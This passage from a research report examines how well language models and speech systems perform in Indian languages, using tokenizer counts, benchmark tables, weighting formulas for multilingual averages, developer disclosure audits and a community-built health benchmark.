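The simplest cause of an ability gap is a lack of training text. Vaidya and colleagues report that the ten Indian languages with the largest shares make up about 0.47% of Common Crawl, a web archive that many developers use for training. Hindi accounts for 0.20% and Assamese for 0.0023%, so the archive contains about 85 times as much Hindi as Assamese.

A model trained on little text in a language will miss ordinary words as well as facts. This can happen even in a widely used language if a word is regional. Vaidya and colleagues describe how Microsoft's Bing Chat, which ran on GPT-4, couldn't produce the Latin American Spanish words for footwear.

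Developers can make more text by translating English documents. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* describes how NVIDIA and AI4Bharat did this for ten of the smaller scheduled languages, including Bodo, Dogri and Santali. Long Santali documents were hard to translate whole, so the team cut them into overlapping pieces and had Gemma 4 31B choose the best version of each passage. Native readers still need to check the results.

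Translated text can teach a model vocabulary and grammar if the translations are good, but it can't teach facts about Bodo villages that no English document contains. It may also make a model better at reading the translator's style than what Santali speakers write, as happened with the Greek model that did best on machine-translated questions.

### How tokenizers cut Indian scripts

Computers store an English letter as one byte and a character in most Indian scripts as three. Many tokenizers start with single bytes and merge the sequences that occur most often in a large collection of text. If the collection has plenty of English but almost no Odia, a common English word such as "language" becomes a single token, while a single Odia character may take three because the tokenizer never merged its bytes.

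*BrahmicTokenizer-131K* (Shravan, 2026) shows the effect with the Odia sentence ଓଡ଼ିଆ ଭାଷା ଓଡ଼ିଶା ରାଜ୍ୟର ସରକାରୀ ଭାଷା। ("The official language of Odisha state is Odia"). The sentence has six words, so the number of tokens per word is its total token count divided by six.

| Tokenizer | Tokens | Tokens per word |
|---|---|---|
| Tekken, from the French company Mistral | 99 | 16.5 |
| Trimmed version of OpenAI's o200k | 39 | 6.5 |
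| Shravan's own | 21 | 3.5 |

Tekken has no tokens for the Odia script, so the sentence's 31 Odia characters take 93 tokens. The spaces and the closing danda take six more. The English version has eight words and would take about ten tokens at OpenAI's usual rate. The Odia sentence therefore takes about four times as many tokens as the English one with OpenAI's tokenizer and ten times as many with Tekken.

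Shravan also counted tokens per word in FLORES, which has the same sentences in every language. The last column is the average for 11 Indian languages.

| Tokenizer | English | Hindi | Marathi | Tamil | Odia | Indian average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam-30B | 1.24 | 1.39 | 2.00 | 2.36 | 1.97 | 2.14 |
| Gemma 3 | 1.24 | 1.39 | 2.00 | 2.36 | 4.83 | 2.70 |
| GPT-OSS (OpenAI) | 1.22 | 1.64 | 2.57 | 3.15 | 6.79 | 3.10 |
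| Tekken | 1.27 | 1.94 | 3.14 | 3.59 | 18.18 | 4.87 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.23 | 2.95 | 4.27 | 4.92 | 7.61 | 5.10 |
| Qwen3 | 1.26 | 4.75 | 6.70 | 10.00 | 13.60 | 9.36 |
| Llama 3.1 | 1.24 | 2.67 | 3.99 | 12.28 | 16.78 | 10.43 |

Tokens per word can exaggerate the difference between languages, because one Tamil word often expresses what takes several words in English. Tokens per sentence is a fairer comparison. Comparing models on the same language avoids this problem, and the differences are still large. Llama 3.1 uses more than eight times as many tokens for Odia as Sarvam-30B does.

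Petrov and colleagues (2023) and Ahia and colleagues (2023) documented such differences between languages before any of these tokenizers came out, as Shravan notes. Newer tokenizers have reduced the differences but not removed them. *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* (2026) reports that GPT-4o's tokenizer uses 2.32 tokens per word in Nepali and 1.23 in English. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes how developers added Indian vocabulary to an existing tokenizer. The tokenizer's average for eight Indian languages fell from 3.55 to 2.18 tokens per word, and Gujarati improved most, from 3.61 to 1.91.

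Extra tokens raise the price of using a model and make text reach a length limit sooner. IndicParam limits open-weight models to 50 tokens, which with GPT-OSS's tokenizer is enough for about 41 English words but only seven Odia ones.

It is much less clear that extra tokens make a model understand less. Da Silva and Eicher found that languages that needed more tokens tended to have larger gaps (a correlation of 0.455, where 1 would be a perfect match). But these languages also tended to have less data, and once the researchers accounted for that, the correlation fell to 0.10. They used one older OpenAI tokenizer for every model, so the test is weak.

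Sarvam-30B has the most compact tokenizer in the table, but *L3Cube-IndicQuest v2* reports that it scored 17 to 28 points below Gemma 4 31B on factual questions in the Indian languages tested. The judge was an older Gemma model, which might favour its own family, but the size of the difference suggests that an efficient tokenizer can't make up for weaker training.

### Facts that stay in one language

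A model that learns a fact from English text may be unable to recall it in another language. To test this, *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) removed Persian text about the people and things in the test questions from a model's training data, so the model could learn the facts only in English. The model was then asked about those facts in Persian.

The model's transfer score was 39.9%, against a floor of 26.0% for a model without the relevant knowledge. If that floor comes from guessing, only about 19% of the facts transferred, since (39.9 − 26.0)/(100 − 26.0) is 0.19. The experiment shows that a model can fail to give a fact in the user's language even when that fact is in its training data. However, Persian isn't an Indian language, and a large commercial model may transfer far more.

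*When Language Shapes Thought* (2025) explains why facts transfer less easily than reasoning. A model can solve an unfamiliar arithmetic problem by applying general rules, but it can't work out from general rules who wrote a particular Marathi play. The answer must have been in its training data, perhaps in only one language. The paper also found that prompting a model to think in a different language changed which facts it recalled.

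Strong models seem to do much better in Indian languages. Gemma 4 31B scored between 56.9% and 66.9% across the ten languages of *L3Cube-IndicQuest v2*, while Sarvam-30B scored between 33.2% and 48.7%. English isn't always the highest-scoring language on that test, although most Indian languages still score below it.

### Reasoning in English

Many models that reason step by step do so mainly in English, whatever language the question is in. *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* (Kang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) divides the process into three stages: understanding the question, reasoning about it, and writing the answer in the user's language. In one example, the small open-weight model Qwen3-4B writes that a Swahili problem is confusing and does not use the condition that one orange is bad.

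To measure failures of understanding, the researchers put the English version of each question at the start of the model's reasoning. The table shows the percentage of mathematics problems Qwen3-4B then solved, averaged over three runs of 125 problems.

| Problems | English version supplied? | English | Bengali | Telugu | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | no | 96.5 | 83.2 | 69.9 | 29.3 |
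| Easy | yes | 95.2 | 94.4 | 87.7 | 88.0 |
| Hard | no | 53.9 | 44.8 | 40.8 | 28.8 |
| Hard | yes | 54.9 | 49.1 | 50.1 | 50.4 |

On the easy problems, supplying the English version nearly closed the Bengali gap and removed most of the Telugu one. The Swahili score rose by almost 59 points. Swahili is written in Latin letters, so its low starting score is further evidence that poor tokenization of Indian scripts isn't the main cause of such gaps.

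Kang and colleagues also checked whether the model had found the right answer but written it down wrongly, by taking the answer from its reasoning instead of its final reply. They estimate the part of the gap due to understanding as

½[(*S*ᵤ − *S*₀) + (*S*ᵤₜ − *S*ₜ)],

where *S*₀ is the normal accuracy, *S*ᵤ the accuracy with the English version, *S*ₜ the accuracy with the answer taken from the reasoning, and *S*ᵤₜ the accuracy with both. For the easy Telugu problems, this gives ½[(87.7 − 69.9) + (89.3 − 70.9)] = 18.1 points, or 68% of the 26.6-point gap. Writing the answer accounts for another 1.3 points. The researchers attribute the remaining 7.2 to reasoning, although that figure includes anything else the two checks missed.

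Understanding accounts for less of the gap in some other results. By the same formula, it explains 85% of the Bengali gap on easy problems but only 46% on hard ones. These shares are imprecise because they are based on 125 problems.

The English version could also help for reasons unrelated to the model's Telugu. It may correct a faulty Telugu translation, or it may match a problem the model memorized from the English test. Separate evidence from Kang and colleagues makes these explanations less likely to account for the whole improvement. Across five models and ten languages, accuracy on the easy problems closely tracked how well each model translated unrelated sentences into English (a correlation of 0.951).

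Reasoning in English helps most when the answer doesn't depend on the original wording, as in a problem about the price of oranges. It is less suitable for a question about Marathi grammar or a Konkani compound word, because translation can remove the feature being tested. It may also be a poor choice for facts that the model learned mainly from Hindi text. But making a model reason in the user's language often lowers accuracy, according to earlier work cited by Kang and colleagues.

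Their own remedy is to translate only the questions that a model seems to have misunderstood. On the easy problems, translating about a fifth of the questions raised Qwen3-4B's average from 81.1% to 88.0%, and translating every question raised it to 89.4%.

### Translation as a diagnostic

*INDIC QA BENCHMARK* (Singh, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) tests reading comprehension in 11 Indian languages, with and without translation. The model has to find the answer to a question in a passage. In the direct version, everything is in the Indian language. In the other version, the translation system IndicTrans2 translates the passage and question into English, the model answers in English, and IndicTrans2 translates the answer back. The scores below are F1 on a scale of 0 to 100, for models from 2024.

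| Language | Llama 3, direct | Llama 3, via English | Llama 3.1, direct | Llama 3.1, via English | Gemma 2, direct | Gemma 2, via English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odia | 14.2 | 23.8 | 12.8 | 24.4 | 28.8 | 36.4 |
| Punjabi | 22.0 | 30.5 | 32.0 | 29.0 | 43.4 | 45.1 |
| Assamese | 19.2 | 24.1 | 21.3 | 22.5 | 33.0 | 35.6 |
| Marathi | 36.1 | 27.5 | 40.0 | 31.5 | 41.9 | 41.1 |
| Hindi | 41.5 | 30.0 | 46.8 | 26.2 | 44.5 | 43.2 |

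Llama 3 did better in Odia, Punjabi and Assamese when it worked through English translation, but worse in Marathi and Hindi. Each question's answer is in the passage provided, so missing knowledge can't explain much of the model's trouble with Odia. More likely, the model couldn't read the Odia passage well or couldn't write the answer in Odia. Translation helps with both, so the test doesn't show which problem was larger.

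Each translation step can introduce errors, and the translated answer may use different words from the reference, so the lower Hindi score doesn't mean that Llama 3 handles Hindi better than English. These effects took at least 11.5 points off its Hindi score. If they took a similar amount off its Odia score, the 9.6-point gain in Odia understates how poorly the model handles Odia.

Other features of the test favour the route through English. The team also used IndicTrans2 to produce much of the test, often translating from English into Hindi and then into Odia. It kept only items that still resembled the original when translated back. These items are therefore unusually easy for IndicTrans2 to translate, while some of the Odia may be hard to read because it is unnatural. Nobody can tell from the scores whether this bias is larger than the losses from the round trip.

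Comparing models avoids part of the problem, because all of them received the same passages and translations. In Punjabi, going through English raised Llama 3's score by 8.6 points and Gemma 2's by only 1.7, and lowered Llama 3.1's by 3.0. Llama 3.1's direct score in Punjabi was ten points higher than Llama 3's, so going through English no longer helped. In Odia, all three models still gained at least 7.6 points.

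A cleaner test would use human translations and ask for answers that do not need to be translated back, such as a number or a letter. If a model fails the Marathi question about Vijay Tendulkar's plays but passes the English version, it probably has trouble with Marathi or can recall the fact only in English. Giving the model a Marathi passage that states the fact would separate these explanations. A model that still fails has trouble reading Marathi, while one that now succeeds probably could not recall the fact in Marathi.

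### Is the gap closing?

One view is that the ability gap shrinks as models improve. Larger models are trained on more text in every language and translate better, and Kang and colleagues' results suggest that better translation leads to better reasoning. Anthropic's figures are consistent with this view. Claude Fable 5.2 scores within 1% of its English score in both Hindi and Bengali, while Haiku is further behind.

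However, percentages of the English score can make a gap look smaller when the English score is high. If Fable answered 95% of the English questions correctly, it would answer about 94.4% correctly in Hindi, and its error rate would rise from 5.0% to 5.6%, an increase of 11%. GPT-5.6 Luna's error rate on the database questions rises from 49.2% in English to 55.7% in the five Indian languages, an increase of 13%. These increases are similar, even though the two gaps look very different as percentages of the English score.

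A higher English score doesn't guarantee a smaller gap either. In da Silva and Eicher's study, Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest English score, 0.489, and the largest average gap, 0.101. GPT-5.6 Terra had the smallest average gap, 0.062. *IndicDBBench* concludes that neither commercial scale nor training on Indian languages removes the gap, even in languages as large as Hindi and Bengali.

The case for a lasting gap is strongest for the smallest languages. Fon, Aymara and Ayacucho Quechua had the largest losses both on da Silva and Eicher's articles and on FLORES. For India, Vaidya and colleagues cite a study of twenty languages in which older models did much worse in Sindhi and Santali. The study attributed this partly to the lack of a shared script and of a closely related language with more text. If that is right, Maithili and Dogri may catch up sooner than Santali, because they are related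 to Hindi and can use its script.

Both views can be right, since most of the evidence for a closing gap comes from languages such as Hindi and Bengali. Anthropic first reported the gap between English and low-resource languages in the 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the technical document that accompanies the model. But none of the results described here that test frontier models on the same content in different languages cover Bodo, Dogri or Santali. IndicParam's low Bodo scores can't be compared with English scores because the exam has no English version.

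IN22-Gen, one of the test sets that Shravan used to count tokens, already has the same 1,024 sentences in 22 Indian languages. A team could write English questions about these sentences, as da Silva and Eicher did with FLORES, and have current models answer them from the English, Hindi and Santali versions. Asking the same questions without the sentences would show how much of each score comes from reading the sentences.

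## What the scores allow one to say about general capability

A model that can solve hard geometry problems in English may not be able to solve them for someone who writes in Santali. People call a model "capable" of a task if it can do the task in at least one language, but they also use the word to mean that it can do the task in the language a given speaker uses. Results in the model's best language can therefore show that an ability exists, but not that everyone can use it, which depends on the model's worst language.

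English tests are strong evidence that an ability exists. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the two models formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, writing it in a form that software can check. No score in Hindi could show that they lack this ability.

A dangerous ability usually matters if a model has it in any language. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes their overall cyber capabilities as the strongest of any model the company had released. An attacker can give instructions in English whatever language the victims speak, so hacking badly when instructed in Odia would not make a model less dangerous. But a school in Odisha that wants a mathematics tutor needs to know how well the model teaches in Odia.

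### From English scores to every language

To get from high English scores to an ability that speakers of every language can use, one has to assume four things:

1. The English scores reflect real ability.
2. The ability extends beyond the tasks in the tests.
3. The ability doesn't depend on the language of the request.
4. The model can read the request and write the answer in the user's language.

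English scores can overstate ability if a model has memorized the answers or its developer has trained it for a particular test. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many test scores into the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the group's *FAQ* notes that training for particular tests can lead the index to overestimate some models. But the best models have real ability even if some of their scores are too high, because memorization can't explain success on problems that nobody had solved, such as the two in black hole physics that Anthropic credits to its newest models.

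There is also decent evidence that ability extends beyond single tests. Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations* compares how 17 benchmarks rank models. The median rank correlation is 0.73, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. It is still 0.68 for benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding. Epoch acknowledges that some of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. One of the benchmarks covers models from 2019 to 2025, and a 2025 model beats a 2019 model at almost everything. Agreement between English tests also can't show that an ability carries over to Tamil, because the tests may all partly measure skill in English.

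The case that ability doesn't depend on language is strongest for mathematics and coding. A proof or a Python program is correct whatever language the request was in, and many models reason in English anyway. After the repairs to MGSM, GPT-5 scored 99.6% in both English and Telugu. The case is weaker for facts, since the model in the Persian experiment could recall only a minority of the facts it had learned in English. A search engine may supply a missing fact, but it is much less help with a condolence letter in Konkani, because writing good Konkani is most of the task.

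A model that is good at solving problems will still fail if it misreads them. Suppose a model understands 90% of the questions in some language, solves 95% of those it understands, and explains 95% of its solutions clearly. If these steps are independent, users get a clear, correct answer 81% of the time (0.90 × 0.95 × 0.95). Coding tasks avoid most of the loss from unclear explanations because the answer is code. But the model must still understand the request, and GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy at writing database queries was 6.5 points lower when the questions were in Indian languages.

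Translating the question into English first can fix much of this, as the experiments with Qwen3-4B showed. That works for Telugu, which has good translation systems, but is less promising for Santali, because a shortage of text makes both the translation system and the model worse. High English scores are therefore fair evidence that a strong model can do mathematics in Hindi or Telugu, but poor evidence that it can draft a legal notice in Bodo.

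### What "general" means in the Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI describes its index as a single "general capability" scale. Its *Included benchmarks* lists the 59 benchmarks behind the index, which cover mathematics, coding, science, games, office work and other areas. Judging by their names, none tests languages other than English; the "Polyglot" in Aider Polyglot refers to programming languages. The list includes the English benchmarks MMLU and GSM8K but not their translated versions, Global-MMLU and MGSM.

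The index is general in the sense that it covers a range of tasks. Some of the 59 tests may contain a few items in other languages, but none gives a separate score for Hindi. A model could therefore lose all its ability in Hindi and keep nearly the same index value.

Epoch's way of processing the scores also suits the question of whether an ability exists. If a model has several scores on a benchmark, for example at different levels of thinking effort, Epoch takes the highest. It also corrects for known errors in the tests. In the first version of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, 43% of the problems in the three lower tiers had errors. A perfect model would be expected to score only 57%, so Epoch treats 57% as full marks, and a score of 40% becomes about 70%. Anyone who knew a Hindi test's error rate could correct its scores in the same way, but few translated tests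 have a published error rate.

### Do multilingual scores measure language?

Adding translated tests to such an index might not solve the problem, because a test in Korean may mainly measure mathematics. Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026) examined this in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, using three open-weight models (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Qwen3-235B), each with and without thinking.

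The six variants were tested on MT-AIME24, a translated mathematics competition, and INCLUDE, a set of regional-knowledge questions written in local languages. The results were compared with those from English tests of similar skills and with ratings from LMArena, a website where users vote for the better of two models' answers.

They also tried round-trip translation, in which a model translates an English text into another language and back. A model judge compares the result with the original, deducting 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one. A text passes if it scores at least 80. The method needs no reference translation, and it works even if the judge is poor at the other language.

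| Comparison | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| MT-AIME24 and English competition mathematics | 0.94 |
| MT-AIME24 and user preference | −0.09 |
| INCLUDE and English academic knowledge | 0.83 |
| INCLUDE and user preference | −0.26 |
| Round-trip translation and user preference | 0.94 |

The multilingual mathematics scores ranked the models in almost the same order as English mathematics scores did, but in a very different order from user ratings. Thinking accounts for much of that difference. It raised MT-AIME24 scores by more than 20 points, but users rated the thinking versions no higher, and sometimes lower.

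Skorobogat and colleagues also sorted the errors that the thinking version of Qwen3-235B made in 11 languages. In French, Russian and Thai, every error on MT-AIME24 came from faulty reasoning. In Bengali, over 96% of the errors on INCLUDE came from missing or wrong facts. Almost none of the model's errors came from misreading the question.

Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model from the same family, misread many Telugu and Swahili problems in the experiments described earlier. The same translated test can therefore measure mostly mathematics in a large model and mostly reading in a small one. When a model fails to recall a fact, the cause may also be the language of the question, if the model would have recalled the fact when asked in English.

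### How far the correlations go

Six models are a very small sample. Of the 720 ways to rank six models, only six correlate with a given ranking at 0.94 or higher, so chance would produce such a match less than 1% of the time. However, the six models are three pairs of close relatives, which makes the evidence weaker. The correlation of −0.09 is much less informative because its rough 95% range runs from −0.8 to 0.8, so mathematics scores might still track user preference fairly well. Skorobogat and colleagues present the figures as a contrast in direction and also rely on the error analysis.

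The models were chosen to be similar in strength so that size would not drive the results. This makes it easier to separate mathematical ability from language ability, but it also removes the large differences in strength that raise correlations such as Epoch's. If the set included both weak and strong models, mathematics scores and user ratings would probably both rise with overall strength.

The user ratings cover Chinese, French, German, Japanese, Korean, Russian and Spanish. None is an Indian language, and all seven have plenty of text online. If every model writes fluently in a language, users may vote on tone or length. In Odia, where some models write badly, votes might depend much more on basic competence, so the correlations could look quite different. A user with a tax question may also prefer a fluent wrong answer, so preference is not the same as correctness.

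The test has a harder version for Indian languages, in which the model translates 200 English texts into Hindi, then Tamil, then Bengali, then Punjabi and finally back into English. The table shows the percentage of texts that passed, next to the average for three chains of well-resourced languages.

| Model | Well-resourced chains | South Asian chain |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, no thinking | 97.0 | 95.5 |
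| Gemma 4 31B, no thinking | 89.0 | 90.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, thinking | 89.5 | 77.0 |
| GLM-5, thinking | 89.8 | 74.0 |
| Qwen3-235B, no thinking | 67.7 | 48.0 |
| Qwen3-30B, no thinking | 42.3 | 5.0 |

Gemini and Gemma do about as well in the South Asian chain as in the others, while the Qwen models and GLM-5 do much worse there. Two models can therefore score nearly the same in well-resourced languages but differ by 16 points in Indian ones, as GLM-5 and Gemma do.

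Small weaknesses add up over a chain of translations. The chain has five steps, so if errors are independent and equally common at each step, Qwen3.5-397B's score of 77% corresponds to about 95% per step. One weak language can also ruin the result for all four, and the score doesn't show which language it was.

Nobody reads the Hindi in this test, so a model could write stiff Hindi with the wrong level of politeness and still score well by recovering the English. Skorobogat and colleagues tried harder texts, with idioms and ambiguous sentences, and the models ranked in much the same order. They also found that strong models often keep awkward wording through to the end instead of repairing it. But they also compared only the English texts. Ratings by native speakers of 50 Hindi translations from each model would show whether a high round-trip score goes with good Hindi.

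### What an average does with Bodo

A developer with scores in many languages usually reports an average, and the average depends on how much each language counts. Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021), in *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, proposed a formula that makes this choice explicit:

*M* = Σ *w*ₗ*u*ₗ, where *w*ₗ = *n*ₗ^τ / Σ *n*ₖ^τ.

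Here *u*ₗ is the performance in language *l* as a share of the best possible performance, *n*ₗ is the number of speakers, and *w*ₗ is the weight. The sum in the denominator runs over all languages, so the weights add up to 1. Each speaker counts equally when τ = 1, each language counts equally when τ = 0, and values in between are a compromise.

Maheshwari and colleagues list speakers and scores, the inputs to the formula, for IndicParam's 11 languages. Marathi has 99.1 million of the 279.2 million speakers, so it gets 35.5% of the weight at τ = 1. GPT-5 scores 48.4% in Marathi, which contributes 17.2 points to its average. Bodo gets 0.5% of the weight and contributes 0.2 points. The table gives the results for three models, excluding the mixed Sanskrit-English set.

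| Model | Weighted by speakers (τ = 1) | Equal weights (τ = 0) | Worst language (Bodo) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.8 | 56.4 | 48.1 |
| GPT-5 | 45.3 | 43.6 | 31.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 42.1 | 41.6 | 36.4 |

GPT-5 beats DeepSeek-V3.2 on both averages but scores almost five points lower in Bodo. That difference is about two and a half times its standard error, so it is probably not due to chance. Someone who used the averages to choose between these two models for Bodo speakers would pick the one that scores lower in Bodo.

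If GPT-5's Bodo score fell to 25%, the level of random guessing, the model's speaker-weighted average would drop by 0.04 points. If every language counted equally, the average would drop by 0.6 points, which is still easy to miss.

Guessing also makes GPT-5's results look more even than they are. Its Bodo score is about two-thirds of its speaker-weighted average, but only one-third after the correction for guessing used earlier.

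The choice of τ affects where a developer should spend money. Blasi and colleagues found that weighting languages by their number of speakers favours work on Mandarin, Hindi and Spanish, which already have good technology. Weighting all languages equally favours very small languages that research largely ignores. At intermediate values of τ, the priorities include Bengali and Urdu, which have many speakers but comparatively poor technology.

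Blasi and colleagues count a language without results as zero, which confuses a lack of testing with failure. IndicParam covers ten of India's 22 scheduled languages, and GPT-5 averages 43.5% on those ten with equal weights. If the other 12 counted as zero, its average would fall to 19.8%. Hindi would be one of the zeros, even though GPT-5 handles it well on other tests. But leaving out untested languages lets a developer raise the average by not testing the languages its model handles worst. It is better to publish the average for the tested languages along with a list of the untested ones.

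The formula also assumes that an extra point brings the same benefit everywhere. Blasi and colleagues point out that users may not benefit in proportion to the score, and that speakers of the same language may not benefit equally. In one of their examples, question answering worked about 10% less well for speakers of Coastal Swahili in Tanzania than for those in Kenya.

A model's worst-language score tends to understate its ability in that language, because the lowest of several scores is usually low partly by chance. If a model were equally good in 11 languages and each score had a standard error of 1.5 points, the lowest would typically be more than two points below the true value. GPT-5's Bodo score is 7.4 points below its next-lowest, in Konkani, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap. But the Bodo exam may be harder than the others, so a worst-language score is most useful on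 a parallel test, which asks the same questions in every language.

*Evaluating the Diversity, Equity and Inclusion of NLP Technology* (2022) applies the weighted score to Indian languages and adds the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. The coefficient is zero if a model performs equally well in every language. For GPT-5 on IndicParam I get 0.07, or 0.17 after the correction for guessing. A model that guesses every answer would also get about zero, so the coefficient means little without the average. *GlobalBench* reports the coefficient together with both weighted scores.

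### What developers publish

Readers can calculate these figures only if developers publish scores for each language. Uppadhyay and colleagues examined the technical reports, model cards and blog posts for 23 models (15 open-weight and 8 closed) released between 2024 and 2026. They gave each release up to five points, one each for disclosing the languages in the training data, reporting a multilingual test, listing the languages tested, naming a method for detecting contamination, and reporting the results of that detection.

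The 23 releases averaged 1.87 points out of 5, with open-weight models averaging 2.47 and closed models 0.75. Eight releases (35%) reported no multilingual dataset, and 20 (87%) reported no contamination analysis. None of the closed releases disclosed the mix of languages in the training data, and only one listed the languages in which the developer had tested the model.

Developers that reported multilingual results often chose different tests. The most common were INCLUDE, FLORES-200 and MGSM, and each appeared in only four of the 23 releases. Developers almost never used MILU, the large test of Indian exam questions. A reader who wants to compare two models in Marathi will therefore rarely find scores for both on the same test.

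Only Tiny Aya, Command A, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 have reported safety tests in more than one language. The other 19 releases have either safety tests only in English or no reported safety tests.

These figures describe what developers publish, and a company may run many other tests privately. The results also depend on which documents the audit counts. Uppadhyay and colleagues list "GPT", without naming a version, among the models with little multilingual evidence, although OpenAI has published IndQA results for several of its models. Some of the 23 models are now old, so the audit is better evidence of an industry habit than of what any one company does today.

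Anthropic's November 2026 announcement of Claude Fable 5.2 has sections on coding, cybersecurity, and science and engineering, but none on languages. The Global-MMLU scores discussed earlier are on a separate documentation page.

Skorobogat and colleagues' criticism also applies to Global-MMLU, because a raw score depends heavily on how much a model knows. Dividing a model's Hindi score by its English score removes much of that effect, since the questions are the same in both languages. Fable's Hindi score is 99.4% of its English score. This is good evidence that Fable can use what it knows almost as well when asked in Hindi as in English, at least on academic questions, but not that it writes Hindi well.

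## What uneven testing means for fair deployment

Suppose a public health service in Odisha wants to offer a chatbot in Hindi, Odia and Santali. People would ask it about vaccinations, pregnancy and welfare payments, often by voice. Before choosing a model, the service checks the candidates' scores on public benchmarks.

There are plenty of tests for Hindi, fewer for Odia and very few for Santali. MILU's exam questions cover Hindi and Odia but not Santali. IndicParam does include Santali, but a model that can name the author of a Santali poem may not know when a baby's next polio dose is due. Even in Hindi, few tests resemble the work a deployed model would do. *BhashaBench V1* (2025) includes questions about human rights, on which models did notably badly, but these are exam questions too.

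Few tests reflect how people type. IndQA covers Hindi mixed with English, but not Odia mixed with English. AI4Bharat's *Indic LLM-Arena* lets the public try models on text in several Indian languages, including mixed text, and vote on the answers. The votes show which answers people like, so they help in judging tone but not in checking whether a medicine dose is correct.

### Speech and dialect

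Many people who would struggle to type a question in Odia can ask it aloud, so the service also needs software that turns speech into text. In *Voice of India*, Bhogale, Dhir and colleagues (2026) tested 14 such systems on 536 hours of unscripted phone conversations in 15 languages. They measured the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. Their version accepts alternative spellings, so the English word "doctor" counts as correct in either Latin letters or Devanagari.

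The table shows some of the error rates in percent. Lower is better, and a dash means that the system doesn't support the language.

| System | Hindi | Odia | Chhattisgarhi | Bhojpuri | Maithili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam Audio | 5.0 | 14.0 | 17.6 | 20.9 | 24.8 |
| IndicConformer | 8.2 | 14.4 | 31.6 | 35.4 | 24.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 6.0 | 20.9 | 17.2 | 18.4 | 25.6 |
| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 | 7.7 | 20.7 | 20.3 | 23.5 | – |
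| GPT-4o Transcribe | 33.9 | 72.5 | 45.2 | 49.0 | 60.4 |

Bhogale and colleagues treat a 20% word error rate as the limit for practical use, which is lenient for a health service. If errors occur at random, a system with a 5% error rate gets every word of a ten-word question right about 60% of the time, and one with a 14% error rate only 22% of the time. Many errors are harmless, but a missing "not" or a wrong medicine name can change the advice.

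IndicConformer's Odia result may be inflated because the model produced the first draft of the Odia, Assamese, Urdu and Maithili transcripts, which native speakers then corrected. If they left some plausible mistakes in place, the reference transcripts contain some of IndicConformer's own errors, and the model is marked correct when it repeats them. It ranks first or second in all four of these languages but only sixth in Hindi.

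An average for a whole language also hides large differences between places. Average error rates ranged from about 4% to 44% across districts, and Chhattisgarhi speakers living in Tamil Nadu faced error rates of 55% to 65%. The census counts Chhattisgarhi and Bhojpuri under Hindi, so a service that offers "Hindi" will get callers who speak these languages. Even the best system's error rate for them is more than three times its rate for standard Hindi.

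Voice of India doesn't cover Santali, but *Indic DiarBench* (2026) covers it and the other 21 scheduled languages. It tests whether software can transcribe a conversation and tell who said what. It has 108 hours of speech, about five per language, and its meeting recordings have 485 speakers, about 22 per language. That is enough data to reveal that a system can't transcribe Santali at all, but not to show whether a system works equally well in Odisha and Jharkhand.

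### Samiksha, a test built with its users

Samiksha is the closest thing to a test of the planned chatbot. Microsoft Research India, the data company Karya and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project ran this pilot in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) describes it.

The team first interviewed five Indian health organizations, four of which had already used chatbots, about what people ask and what a good answer looks like. They used the interviews to choose eight topics, such as maternal health and care for older people, and four criteria for rating answers: clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness.

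Fifteen native speakers then wrote 810 questions, 270 in each language. One was whether women who often wear jeans, especially at night, are less likely to have children, and another was whether papaya leaves help against dengue. In a third, older women at home say a baby should be breastfed right after birth, but the hospital's doctors prevent it. A test translated from English would be unlikely to include any of these.

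The team also tried translating 260 English questions from the logs of a real chatbot into each language, but left them out of the evaluation because many made little sense without the rest of the conversation. In one, a user asked how to take "the shadow pill". The user almost certainly meant Chhaya ("shadow"), a contraceptive that the Indian government distributes, and a model that answers other medical questions well could still fail to help them.

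Three models answered the 810 questions, and 23 native speakers rated the answers. On average, the raters scored Qwen3-235B highest, with the Indian model Sarvam-M close behind and Llama 3.1 405B last. In direct comparisons, they also preferred Qwen3 to Sarvam-M in all three languages, though only slightly in Malayalam. The model made for Indian languages was therefore not the best choice for Indian users, at least among these three models, all now old. Language models used as judges were a poor substitute for the raters because they nearly always gave high scores, and their scores correlated only weakly with the human ones (about 0.13).

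The pilot has limits that matter for a health service. The raters judged accuracy by general impression, and some told the team they found this hard. In the breastfeeding example, an answer that agrees with the doctors may sound trustworthy even though the World Health Organization recommends starting breastfeeding within an hour of birth. Hamna and colleagues conclude that experts need a separate set of criteria for accuracy and safety.

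The health organizations also wanted chatbots to ask for missing details before giving advice. The pilot couldn't test this properly because each model gave only one reply. The people who wrote the questions were aged 19 to 36 and used chatbots regularly, and all but one had studied beyond high school. A 60-year-old Santali speaker using a chatbot for the first time may ask very different questions.

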